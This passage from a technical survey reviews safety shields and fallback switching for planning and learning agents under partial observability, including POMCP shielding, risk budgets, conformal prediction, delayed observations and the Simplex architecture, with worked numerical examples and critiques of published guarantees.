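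Without a shield, the number of unsafe visits depends on the penalties. On Obstacle, the penalty for hitting an obstacle was only 5 points, against a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target, so avoiding obstacles did little to raise the planner's total reward. A larger penalty would probably have reduced the collisions but could not have guaranteed zero. The 192 unsafe visits on Refuel(12,8) are consistent with a robot that uses up its 8 units of charge and then stands still for the rest of the roughly 200 steps.

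With only ten runs, chance can also affect the results a lot. On Rocks(6,3) with pruning at the root, the reward was 492.6 with the shield for the whole model and 840.6 with the room-by-room shield, although the room-by-room shield is normally at least as strict.

### The cost in time

Sheng and colleagues call the effect of shielding on planning time "negligible". This is true of Refuel, where checking every action made planning faster on all three models because the search skipped branches that the shield had deleted.

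This is not true of the other two tasks. On Rocks(9,6), the largest model, the time per step rose from 0.87 seconds to 1.33 with pruning at the root and 1.40 with checks throughout, increases of 53% and 61%. On Rocks(6,3) it doubled, and on Obstacle(9) it more than doubled with checks throughout. The shield never added more than 0.53 seconds to the average step. A robot that plans a new step every two seconds would not be affected. A robot that must decide once a second could run Rocks(9,6) without the shield but not with it, unless it ran fewer simulations and accepted worse plans. The slowest shielded step must therefore fit the robot's deadline, and the published averages do not show whether it does.

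### States that the samples miss

The more serious problem is that POMCP's particles are a sample, and a sample can omit a possible state. If a state has probability p, then n independent samples all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is about 37%.

Suppose the agent at the two doors assigns a probability of 0.0001 to the danger being on the right and the rest to the left. The support of this belief is {L, R}, so the shield forbids both doors. If the belief is approximated with 10,000 particles, all of them are L in 37% of cases. A shield that uses the particles as the support then looks up {L} and allows the right door.

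Subsets of winning supports are also winning, so a state missing from the particles can make the shield more lenient but never stricter. The planner would need about 46,000 particles to lower the chance of missing a state of probability 0.0001 to 1%, and about 4.6 million for a state of probability 0.000001. The simulator can also miss rare outcomes because it draws only one outcome for each particle.

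Harm from this gap is rare. The agent at the doors would have to be in the state that its particles miss, which happens about once in 27,000 such decisions. Ten runs would almost certainly not reveal it. But the requirement was a probability of zero, which a shield that relies on particles does not meet. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that sampled beliefs can omit unsafe states, but say that enough particles can provide the guarantee. However, no finite number of random samples is certain to include every state.

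The remedy is to estimate rewards with particles and track the support separately with the exact update rule. That rule requires the graph of possible transitions and observations, which the designer already needed to compute the shield.

### Running out of battery

Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, combine POMCP with exact belief supports. Their agents use up a resource such as battery charge, can recharge fully at certain places, and must reach a goal without running out. The shield applies to simulated actions in the search tree, to simulated actions beyond it, and to the action finally chosen. Each node stores its belief support, which the program computes from the support of its parent node.

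A designer could include the charge in the state, as the Refuel model does, but a battery with 1,000 levels would make the model about 1,000 times as large. Ajdarów and colleagues instead compute a threshold τ(B, a) for each support and action, the smallest charge at which the action is safe. With a charge of ℓ, the agent may take the actions

shield(B, ℓ) = { a : ℓ ≥ τ(B, a) }.

Suppose a robot does not know which of two corridors it is in. Moving forward uses one unit of battery and reveals the corridor. The nearest charger is then three or six units away, depending on the corridor. The robot needs at least seven units to be allowed to move forward, however likely the shorter distance is.

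The algorithm must also keep the agent out of traps, where it can recharge forever but cannot be sure of reaching the goal. It works on pairs of a belief support and a guess at the true state, which avoids the error in the earlier guard example. For each charger, it checks whether any amount of charge gives the agent some chance of reaching the goal without running out. If none does, it deletes the charger from the model and checks the remaining ones again. In the model, the agent cannot go on forever without using charge unless it has reached the goal. An agent that entered a trap without a charger would therefore eventually run out, so a shield against running out also keeps the agent out of the trap.

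Although the state is hidden, Ajdarów and colleagues assume that the agent can read its battery level and recognize a charging place when it is at one. If the battery sensor may be off by up to ε, the agent can subtract ε from the reading and round down. This works only when the error has a known limit.

Ajdarów and colleagues tested the shield on seven models. No shielded agent ran out of charge in any run, but results without the shield varied widely. On grids where an underwater vehicle drifts with the current and has a noisy position sensor, the unshielded vehicle avoided running out in 61% of runs on the smallest grid and in 4% to 8% on the three larger ones. The shielded vehicle reached its goal in 87% to 98% of runs, compared with 3% to 60% for the unshielded one. Ordinary POMCP does not take the resource into account, so the researchers treated an empty battery as a breakdown that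 kept the agent from reaching its goal. This penalty was not enough to teach the planner to recharge in time.

On a map of Manhattan with real charging stations and hidden traffic conditions, the shielded car reached its goal in 50% of runs and the unshielded car in 56%. Ajdarów and colleagues attribute the difference to the unshielded car taking a quick route with a small risk of running out of charge, which happened in one run. This is plausible, but with only 100 runs for each car, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

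Computing the shield took 494 seconds for the largest underwater grid, which has 400 states, and 65 seconds for Manhattan, which has 22,434. In Manhattan, the car's position is known and only the traffic is hidden, so the supports are probably much smaller. On the largest underwater grid, planning one step took 34 seconds with the shield and 29 without, both too slow for most vehicles.

### Rules learned from the planner's own choices

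The shields described so far need a complete graph of the model. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) instead starts from an expert's rule with missing values, such as x in "go fast only if the probability of a clear path is at least x". A solver chooses the x that explains as many of the planner's earlier decisions as possible. The shield then blocks decisions that do not fit the rule. Their earlier paper, *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced such shields, and the 2023 version adds an explicit limit on risk.

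Their running example is a robot that travels along a path whose segments are clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot cannot see which. At full speed, the risk of a collision is

0.028 p₀ + 0.11 p₁ + 0.25 p₂,

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the three conditions. The rule allows full speed if p₀ ≥ x₁ *or* p₂ ≤ x₂, and the solver must choose x₁ and x₂ so that the risk is below 5% when p₀ is exactly x₁ and p₂ is exactly x₂.

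As printed, this rule does not keep the risk below 5%. A robot that is certain of light obstruction passes the test because p₂ = 0, but its risk at full speed is 11%. Replacing "or" with "and" solves the problem, because the risk is then highest where the solver checked it. Calculating the risk from the current belief and comparing it with 5% would be even simpler.

The shield checks only the first action of each search. It also allows decisions that miss the rule by a small margin, which loosens the limit further. If the rules forbid every action, it falls back on a default safe one. To test the shield, Mazzi and colleagues gave POMCP a bad exploration constant c or too few simulations. They report that the shield improved the planner's rewards, which suggests that it is useful for catching a planner's mistakes.

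Such a shield does not rule out harm, but it suits tasks where some risk is unavoidable. The sampling gap also matters less here, because omitting a state of probability 0.0001 changes the estimated risk by at most about 0.0001, which is small next to a limit of 5%.

### Pushing the agent towards its goal

An ordinary shield lets the agent avoid making progress, for example by listening at the doors forever. *Follow the STARs*, by Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), lets the user adjust how strongly the shield pushes the agent to make progress while the system is running. This adjustment doesn't affect safety, because unsafe actions always have probability zero.

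The method counts how often the agent could have made progress but did not. It multiplies this count by a user-set parameter γ, adds the result to the probability of each action that would make progress, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It then sets any rescaled probability at or below a threshold θ to zero.

Suppose the agent knows that the danger is on the left, and its policy listens 90% of the time and opens the right door 10% of the time. With γ = 0.1, the probability of opening the door is 40% after five listens in a row. With θ = 0.05, the agent can no longer listen after about 170 listens and has to open the door. With γ = 1, this happens after about 17. A low γ lets the agent pursue the learned policy's reward for longer, and the user can raise γ when the goal becomes urgent, for example after an alarm.

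The proof assumes that the agent sees the state and that the graph is known. To handle hidden states, the method would have to run on the belief-support MDP and also track a guess at the true state, as the battery shield does. The belief-support MDP alone would not be enough, because of the problem in the guard example.

Anand and colleagues also tried the method where its assumptions do not hold. In a simulated moon landing, they trained a policy to land safely anywhere, then used the shield to steer the lander to a randomly placed pad. The lander's motion depends on eight quantities, but the shield used only a 60 × 60 grid of positions and a crude guess at what each thruster does. Over 200 landings, the policy hit the pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with a shield that only blocked actions, and 87% with a shield that also pushed the lander towards the pad. A rough model can therefore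 be good enough to guide an agent, but there is no proof that the lander will avoid a crash.

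## Setting a risk limit when sensors err or report late

In the two-door example so far, listening has always revealed where the danger is. Suppose it is right only 85% of the time, as in the standard tiger problem. In state L, the agent hears "left" with probability 0.85 and "right" with probability 0.15, and in state R these probabilities are reversed. Either sound can occur in either state, so no reading removes a state from the support. The support stays {L, R} however often the agent listens, so the shield always blocks both doors, even after a hundred readings of "left" in a row.

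If a position sensor is never off by more than one cell, each reading still rules out all the cells further away. But a support-based shield becomes useless when any reading can come from nearly any state, as can happen when a neural network interprets camera images. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tests such a shield on TaxiNet, a model of an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. No belief support was winning, so the shield blocked almost every run at the first step.

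The designer can instead accept a small risk and let the shield use the probabilities in the belief.

### How often to listen

Each reading of "left" multiplies the odds of L against R by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each reading of "right" divides them by the same number. Opposite readings cancel, so only the lead of one sound over the other matters. If the agent has heard "left" k more times than "right", the probability that the danger is on the right is

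1 / (1 + 5.67ᵏ).

The table shows this risk for an agent that listens until one sound leads by k and then opens the other door. The last column is for an agent that does this at 100 separate pairs of doors.

| Lead k | Average number of listens | Risk at one pair of doors | Risk over 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 15% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.55% | 42% |
| 4 | 5.7 | 0.097% | 9% |
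| 5 | 7.1 | 0.017% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 8.6 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

A shield with a limit of 1% per decision therefore opens a door only after a lead of three.

This shield needs correct probabilities, which a support-based shield does not. If listening is actually right 75% of the time, the risk after a lead of three is 3.6%, more than six times what the agent calculates. The calculation also assumes that each reading errs independently. If an echo makes the danger sound as if it were on the wrong side for as long as the agent stands there, listening again just repeats the first reading, and the risk stays at 15%.

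### A limit for the whole run

If an agent takes a 1% risk at each of 100 independent decisions, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total at 1%, the limit for each decision has to be about 0.01%. In the door example, this requires a lead of six, so the agent listens about twice as many times as before.

The designer can also set a risk budget for the whole run and let the agent divide it unevenly among decisions. The shield subtracts the risk of each action taken and blocks any action whose risk exceeds what remains. The probability of an accident during the run is at most the largest total risk the agent can take, even if the decisions are not independent. When the budget runs out, the agent must still have a safe action, such as listening. If the agent will face an unavoidable risk later, the shield has to reserve part of the budget for it.

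A risk budget like this can block more actions than necessary. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies how much freedom a shield can leave the agent while still enforcing a limit on the whole run. In one example, the agent can accept or decline each of two 10% risks, then faces a third it cannot avoid. The total risk is 19% if it accepts one and 27.1% if it accepts both. Under a 20% limit, the shield should allow the second risk only if the agent declined the first. A shield that applies the same threshold at every step, regardless of history, allows either both or neither.

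Even a shield that remembers the history cannot always both enforce a risk limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that always causes harm, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always causes harm. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room, so when the agent chooses the harmful action, the shield cannot tell which kind of policy it is following. Heck and colleagues prove that such a model exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. When the limit is zero, a shield can do both.

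They propose several compromises. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches that chance did not take. It adds up the extra risk along the agent's path, weighting each risk by the probability of getting that far. In the coin example, the shield counts the harmful action as only a 50% risk in either room, so it allows the action in both, and the true risk is 100%. The *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other branches. It enforces the limit, but in experiments it allowed no more than a shield that permits only the safest actions.

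A third design starts from the safest actions and gradually adds others from a log of the agent's past choices. It adds a choice only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The shield has to wait until the end of a run to update, because updating during the run would allow the harmful action in whichever room the agent had entered, and the risk would again be 100%. This design gives the agent more freedom and keeps the limit for every run, but it can need a very large log.

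Heck and colleagues assume that the agent sees the state. For a POMDP, one could replace the states with beliefs, but the number of possible beliefs can grow with every observation.

### When the error rates come from data

In practice, an engineer has to estimate a sensor's error rate. Suppose listening was right in 85 of 100 trials and is equally reliable on both sides. A standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 76% to 91%. If the accuracy is at the lower end, three "left" readings and no "right" readings leave a risk of 2.8%, and the agent needs four "left" readings to get below 1%.

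Scarbro and Mangal build a shield on this idea, for systems whose transition probabilities are known:

1. Compute a shield as if the agent could see the state.
2. Use labelled sensor data to calculate an interval for the probability of each observation in each state.
3. At run time, track every belief that fits the history for some error rates within the intervals.
4. Allow an action only if, under every one of these beliefs, the shield from step 1 would allow it with probability at least β.

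The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, so the program keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. It updates these bounds by linear programming, an optimization method. In a two-state example, the first state starts with a probability between 40% and 60%. The sensor then gives a reading that has a probability of 70% to 90% in the first state and 20% to 40% in the second. This raises the first state's probability to between 54% and 87%. An action that is safe only in the first state is therefore at least 54% likely to be safe, so it passes if β is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6.

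The guarantee is for a run of H steps. Let γ be the smallest probability with which an action allowed in step 1 keeps the system in its safe set. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the probability of a safe run is at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

The user chooses the required probability that the intervals estimated from the data contain the true rates. The guaranteed probability of safety falls quickly as runs get longer. With γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the highest β that Scarbro and Mangal tried, it is only 36% for a run of 20 steps. Raising it to 99% would require a β of about 0.9995.

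The experiments tested the shield with a trained policy, using 200 runs for each setting. A run that ends in a deadlock counts as "stuck". Obstacle is a 7 × 7 version of the grid task, with 50 states and only three observations. The table gives each shield's results at the β value with the fewest failures.

| Task | What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
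| TaxiNet | one belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | one belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle | set of beliefs | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Tracking a set of beliefs reduced failures on both tasks, but the aircraft still failed in a quarter of its runs. Picking β after seeing the results makes the failure rates look slightly better than they are. On a pole-balancing task, where a single observation almost identifies the state, every shield completed 97% to 99% of runs at its best setting. A version of Refuel with 344 states was too large for the method.

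Many runs get stuck because the shield in step 1 relies on the agent seeing the state later. Like the combined shields for split models, it can let the agent enter a situation where every possible state has a safe action, but no single action is safe in enough of those states. Scarbro and Mangal chose this approach because computing a shield directly for sets of beliefs takes too long.

Each state has its own intervals for the sensor's error rates, so the intervals stay valid if the agent visits some states more often than it did during data collection. They fail if fog or a new camera pushes the error rates outside them. They also don't account for errors that repeat from one image to the next, like the echo at the doors.

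### Sets of states from a camera

Conformal prediction turns a network's single guess into a set of states that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. A typical version works like this:

1. Collect images that the network has not trained on and label them with their true states.
2. Give each image an error score, such as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
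3. Choose a cutoff that about 95% of the scores do not exceed. For 825 images, this is the 785th smallest score.
4. For a new image, report every state whose score is at or below the cutoff.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with a shield designed for an agent that sees the state. The new shield allows an action only if the original one allows it in every state of the reported set. It does not need a model of how states produce images.

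The 95% is an average over images like those used for calibration. If 4% of those images are foggy, the set could be wrong in every foggy image and still be right 95% of the time overall, as long as it is right in 99% of the others. The guarantee also requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Using the shield can break this condition, because Scarbro and colleagues collect their calibration data without it, and a shielded vehicle visits different positions. They therefore describe a guarantee for each step as a goal and leave the proof to future work.

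They do prove a bound on the probability of harm over a whole run, but only for an agent that always perceives the state correctly. If the risk limit for each action is λ and the agent never gets stuck, the probability of harm within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 10%, the strictest limit in their experiments, the bound for 30 steps is 96%.

The experiments used a small simulated robot in place of a taxiing aircraft. At 95% coverage, the robot was more likely to succeed with the conformal shield than with a shield that used only the network's single prediction. At 99% and 99.5%, the prediction sets were larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more, and it was less likely to succeed than with the single-prediction shield.

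Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches on the camera data from this study. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the shield that tracks a set of beliefs failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At the settings with the most completed runs, the conformal shield completed 25%, and a shield that tracks one belief completed 38%.

The conformal shield gets stuck so often partly because it processes each image separately. At the two doors, a single reading is right only 85% of the time, so a set with 99% coverage nearly always has to be {L, R}. The shield would then keep both doors closed forever, as the support-based shield does. A designer could avoid this by calibrating on sequences of readings instead of single readings.

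### Recalibrating among pedestrians

Calibration can also continue while the robot moves. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) simulate a robot crossing a grid among pedestrians whose paths come from real recordings. The robot sees where the pedestrians are but knows its own position only to within a 2 × 2 block.

A neural network predicts where the pedestrians will be in each of the next three steps. The program draws a circle around each prediction, with a radius based on the network's last 30 errors. For the next three steps, a shield keeps every state in the robot's belief support at least half a cell outside these circles. The robot plans with POMCP, and the shield checks simulated actions up to three steps ahead.

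To set the radius, the program uses a number λ, roughly the share of recent errors that the circle may leave out. It updates λ after each step:

λ ← λ + α(δ − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the last prediction error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise, δ is the target rate of misses, and α sets how fast λ changes. Sheng and colleagues use δ = 0.05 and α = 0.0008. A miss lowers λ, which tends to enlarge the circles, and a run of successes slowly shrinks them again.

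The resulting guarantee is an average over time. Over T steps, the average probability of keeping the required distance is at least

1 − δ − (λ₀ + α)/(Tα),

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ. If λ₀ is 0.05, the last term is 63.5/T. The bound is then below zero for runs of up to 66 steps, and it takes 6,350 steps for this term to fall to 1%. So the guarantee tells the designer little about a single short trip.

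The average holds even if pedestrians change their behavior, because the update corrects for it. But a sudden change can cause many misses in a short time. Over 10,000 steps, a 5% rate allows 500 misses, and they could all happen in a row. The proof also assumes that the robot sees every pedestrian and that its particles represent the belief accurately.

In tests across nine settings, the shielded robot always met the 95% target, keeping its distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time. Without a shield, it did so 87.2% to 94.4% of the time. With 200 pedestrians, the shield nearly doubled the travel time, from 40 to 74 seconds. The closest approach in each of these runs averaged 0.25 cells, half the required distance, which is possible only if the robot came too close at some point in at least half of the runs. A robot can therefore meet a 95% target for time spent at a safe distance and still come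 too close on at least half of its trips.

### Making dangerous actions less likely

The shields described so far either allow or block an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that instead raises or lowers each action's probability according to how safe the action is. The designer writes rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". If the sensor readings give a 0.8 probability of an obstacle ahead, then accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

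If π(a) is the probability that the learned policy takes action a, the shielded policy takes it with probability

π⁺(a) = π(a) P(safe | a) / P(safe),

where P(safe) is the average safety of the learned policy's actions. Suppose the agent at the doors has heard "left" once, and its policy listens 20% of the time and opens each door 40% of the time. Listening is safe, the right door is safe with probability 0.85 and the left door with probability 0.15, so P(safe) is 0.6. The shielded policy listens 33% of the time, opens the right door 57% of the time and the left door 10% of the time. Its safety rises from 60% to 83%.

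The shield guarantees that in each state, the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original, judged by the designer's rules and the sensor's probabilities. It does not limit the risk of a step or a run. If the policy always opens the left door, the shield changes nothing, because it can only raise the probability of actions the policy already sometimes takes. Yang and colleagues therefore also penalize unsafe policies during training. Since the rules give a safety value for every action, the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous action without trying it, which an agent with an ordinary mask cannot do.

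Experiments tested the method on two grid games and a car-racing game, with sensors more than 99% accurate. Agents using the method broke the safety rules 51% less often than agents without a shield, and 25% less often than agents with a shield that rounded each sensor reading to "obstacle" or "no obstacle". In the racing game, agents with the rounding shield committed 18% more violations than agents without a shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not measure the car's momentum.

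In a game with moving ghosts, extending the rules to look three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30%. But evaluating the rules took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

The method assumes that the sensor's probabilities are correct, so a network that assigns high probability to a wrong reading in unfamiliar conditions can make a dangerous action more likely. The basic method also uses only current sensor readings. To use several readings, as in the door example, the designer would have to supply a belief in place of the current readings.

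### Observations that arrive late

A late observation can be easier to handle than a wrong one, because the amount of change during the delay is limited. If a pedestrian moves at most 1 metre in half a second, they are within 3 metres of their last observed position 1.5 seconds later. The shield can treat all the positions in that range as a belief support and allow only actions that are safe for all of them.

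*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for computing shields that handle observation delays up to a fixed number of steps. The shield works from the last state it received and the actions the agent has chosen since then. The algorithm first solves the problem without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. At each stage, it deletes the states from which the agent can no longer guarantee safety. A longer delay never makes a state safer, so later stages can leave out the deleted states, which makes those stages smaller. The computation can still grow exponentially with the delay.

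If the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield must replace it without knowing the current state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues average a score over all the states the system could be in and choose the action with the best average. One score, *robustness*, is the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state. The other, *controllability*, is the longest delay at which the agent can still guarantee safety from that state. The two scores gave similar results. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis covering this method, also includes a version that gives the agent a list of safe actions in advance.

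In a driving simulator, the shields had to prevent crashes at a junction and a pedestrian crossing, with delays of up to three time steps of half a second each. For a three-step delay, computing the shield took 167 seconds for the junction and 119 seconds for the crossing. The car braked earlier as the delay grew, and it never broke the safety requirement. At the crossing, the shield sometimes had no allowed action, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute to rounding positions and speeds to a grid.

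Longer delays also made the agent less effective. In a grid game, a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps.

This guarantee covers every step of every run and does not use probabilities. It fails if an observation takes longer to arrive than the assumed maximum or if something moves faster than the model allows. The model assumes pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, so a jogger could break the guarantee.

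### Learning from past accidents

All of these methods require someone to specify in advance what is dangerous. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, 2022) considers agents that do not know which actions are catastrophic in which states. When an agent causes a catastrophe, the shield records the state and action and blocks that combination from then on. Agents with different tasks in the same environment can share the record, so a combination that was catastrophic for one agent is blocked for all of them.

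The shield guarantees that no agent repeats a recorded mistake. This does not limit the risk of a step or a run, because each mistake must happen once before the shield can block it. If 1,000 combinations of state and action are catastrophic, the group could cause 1,000 catastrophes before the record is complete.

The shield must also recognize the situation when it recurs, which is hard if the state is hidden. Suppose it records each accident under what the agent saw, which was two closed doors. After one accident at each door, it blocks both doors forever. If it records accidents under the true state instead, it needs a belief to judge whether the agent is in that state again, and a limit on how much risk to accept. The record is also valid only while the environment stays the same. If the danger moves, the shield will keep blocking actions that have become safe and will allow newly dangerous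 ones until they cause harm.

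## Choosing a fallback policy and the moment to switch

A fallback policy can prevent harm only if it takes over early enough, but if it takes over too early, the learned policy rarely controls the system. The right moment to switch depends on the fallback. We assume for now that the decision module knows the exact state.

### The parts of the Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, the learned policy and the fallback policy both compute a command at each step, and the decision module passes one of the two to the plant, which is the physical system under control, such as a car or an aircraft. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional design, in which engineers certify the fallback policy and the decision module before use.

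The learned policy must not be able to disable the other parts. It could get stuck in an infinite loop or crash an operating system that it shares with them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) recommends setting a time limit, after which the module continues without a new command, and running the untrusted software on separate hardware.

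### The switching rule

Simulating the learned policy for a few seconds, and switching if the simulation enters a bad state, does not guarantee safety. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a three-state example. The system starts in a state where the fallback could hold it forever. The learned policy proposes moving to a second state, from which both policies lead to a crash. The second state is not itself bad, so a switching module that looks one step ahead allows the move, making the crash certain. Looking ten steps ahead does not help if the crash is eleven steps away. Miller and colleagues easily found simulated vehicle and aircraft scenarios in which such modules let the system break its safety limits.

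The rule that works is that the learned policy may act until the next check only if, whatever it does in that time, the fallback can still keep the system safe afterwards. The module checks two conditions:

- Every state the system could enter before the next check is safe.
- Every state it could be in at the next check lies in the fallback's recoverable region R.

If either condition fails, the fallback acts until the next check.

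The region R must contain no bad states. Also, if the fallback acts from any state in R, the system must stay safe until the next check and be in R at that time. The proof that the system stays safe is by induction:

1. The system starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at some check. If the learned policy passes the test, the two conditions ensure that the system stays safe and is in R at the next check. If the learned policy fails, the fallback acts, and the definition of R ensures the same.
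3. The system is therefore in R at every check and safe in between.

The proof assumes nothing about the learned policy except the physical limits on what it can make the plant do. It also assumes that the model includes everything the real plant can do and that the module and the switch work.

### A braking car

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a wall. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the module checks every 0.5 seconds. The fallback policy is full braking. A car with speed v and braking rate b stops in v²/(2b), which is 10 m here.

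A module that switched with exactly 10 m left would often switch too late, because the car could pass that point between checks. In the worst case, the learned policy accelerates as hard as it can for the next 0.5 seconds. The car then travels 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s, from which it needs 12.1 m to stop. The learned policy may therefore keep control only if there is at least 17.35 m of free road. In general, with greatest acceleration a and a check every T seconds, the distance required is

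vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

If the car has exactly 17.35 m of road and the learned policy accelerates fully, the car has 12.1 m left at the next check and is moving at 11 m/s. The test then requires 20.15 m, so the fallback takes over and the car stops right at the wall. If the car has slightly less than 17.35 m at the first check, the fallback takes over immediately and the car stops more than 7 m short of the wall, unless the module returns control to the learned policy before it stops.

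More frequent checks reduce this reserve:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Required with a check every 0.5 s | Required with a check every 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 6.35 m | 3.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 17.35 m | 11.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 54.35 m | 42.8 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 111.35 m | 94.2 m |

The module can also reduce the reserve if it receives the proposed command and the car holds that command until the next check. At 10 m/s, a proposal to keep the same speed requires only 15 m, with 5 m to travel before the next check and 10 m to stop. The worst-case test is necessary if the learned policy may change its command between checks or if the module does not receive the command.

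These numbers hold only if the model is accurate. If worn brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of 5, a car that uses the whole reserve hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s. Measurement errors in speed or distance also increase the distance required. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may fail after a physical fault because the fault changes the plant for which engineers designed the fallback.

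The same rule can protect a battery. Phan, Yang and colleagues simulated a rover that has no map and must not run out of power. Its fallback is to retrace its recorded path to the last charging station it passed. The rover turns back when its charge is no more than

E + E₁₈₀ + E + (1 + ε)F,

where E is the most energy it can use before the next check, E₁₈₀ is the energy for turning around, and F is the energy it has used since the station. The second E pays for retracing the distance covered before the next check, and ε allows for a return trip that costs more than the outward one.

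In one run, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07. The researchers had assumed no errors and set ε to zero. If the return trip had taken 0.3% more energy, the rover would have stopped short of the station, so a real rover would need a larger ε.

The rover also shows that a fallback may involve several programs, since one program chooses the destination and another steers. If only the first switches to its fallback, the rover heads for the station by a new route, which could use an amount of energy with no known limit. Phan, Yang and colleagues therefore make both programs switch together.

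### Proving a region in advance

For the car, a formula describes the recoverable region. For other plants, engineers often look for a function V of the state that never increases while the fallback is in control. If V starts at or below some value c, it stays at or below c, so the set of states with V ≤ c is recoverable as long as it contains no bad state.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which an object's position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. The fallback applies an acceleration of −x − v, and the function is

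V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v².

Under the fallback, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², so it never increases. All states with V ≤ 1 are within the limits, so they form a recoverable region. At run time, the module only has to calculate V for the states that the system could reach by the next check. In the paper's worked example, the printed switching condition is reversed and would turn on the fallback deep inside the region. The general algorithm later in the paper is correct.

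A region found this way is usually smaller than it could be. For example, an object at rest at x = 0.95 has V = 1.08, so the test rejects it, although the fallback would bring it back safely.

For linear plants with linear limits, standard optimization methods can compute a fallback and its region together. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) describe Simplex designs that use a linear fallback to make this region large. Mehmood and colleagues note that no such direct method exists for nonlinear plants, and that this has limited the use of Simplex.

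Another difficulty is that many proof methods can handle only a few variables, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) points out. A car driving among obstacles it has not seen before needs a region that covers every possible arrangement of them, and each obstacle adds variables.

### Simulating the fallback at each step

Model predictive shielding, Bastani's method, avoids computing the whole region by testing one state at a time. It requires only a small set of states from which the fallback is known to stay safe forever, such as a car at rest. Hobbs and colleagues call this a backup set. At each step, the module does the following:

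1. Simulate the learned policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the backup set without passing through a bad state, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, let the fallback act.

The backup set extends the guarantee beyond the end of the simulation. Without it, the simulation would show only that the system stays safe for N steps, and the system could crash at step N + 1. The induction proof still works, because if the fallback can reach the backup set within N steps, it can still reach it within N steps after taking the first one. If the simulation takes too long, the module can treat it as a failure and let the fallback act.

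A new obstacle only changes what the simulation checks for, so this method suits unfamiliar surroundings. But the simulation covers a finite series of moments, and the plant could enter a bad state between two of them. At 20 m/s, a car simulated every 0.5 seconds moves 10 m between points, so the simulation could miss a collision with a parked truck. Hobbs and colleagues recommend finer time steps or a safety margin. They also note that long simulations are more sensitive to errors in the model, so it helps to prove a larger backup set, which the fallback can reach sooner.

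Bastani builds the fallback from two policies. A recovery policy brings the system to the backup set, and a second policy keeps it there. The recovery policy can be an unverified neural network, because the module checks each of its trajectories before relying on it. A bad recovery policy makes the module intervene more often but does not make the system unsafe.

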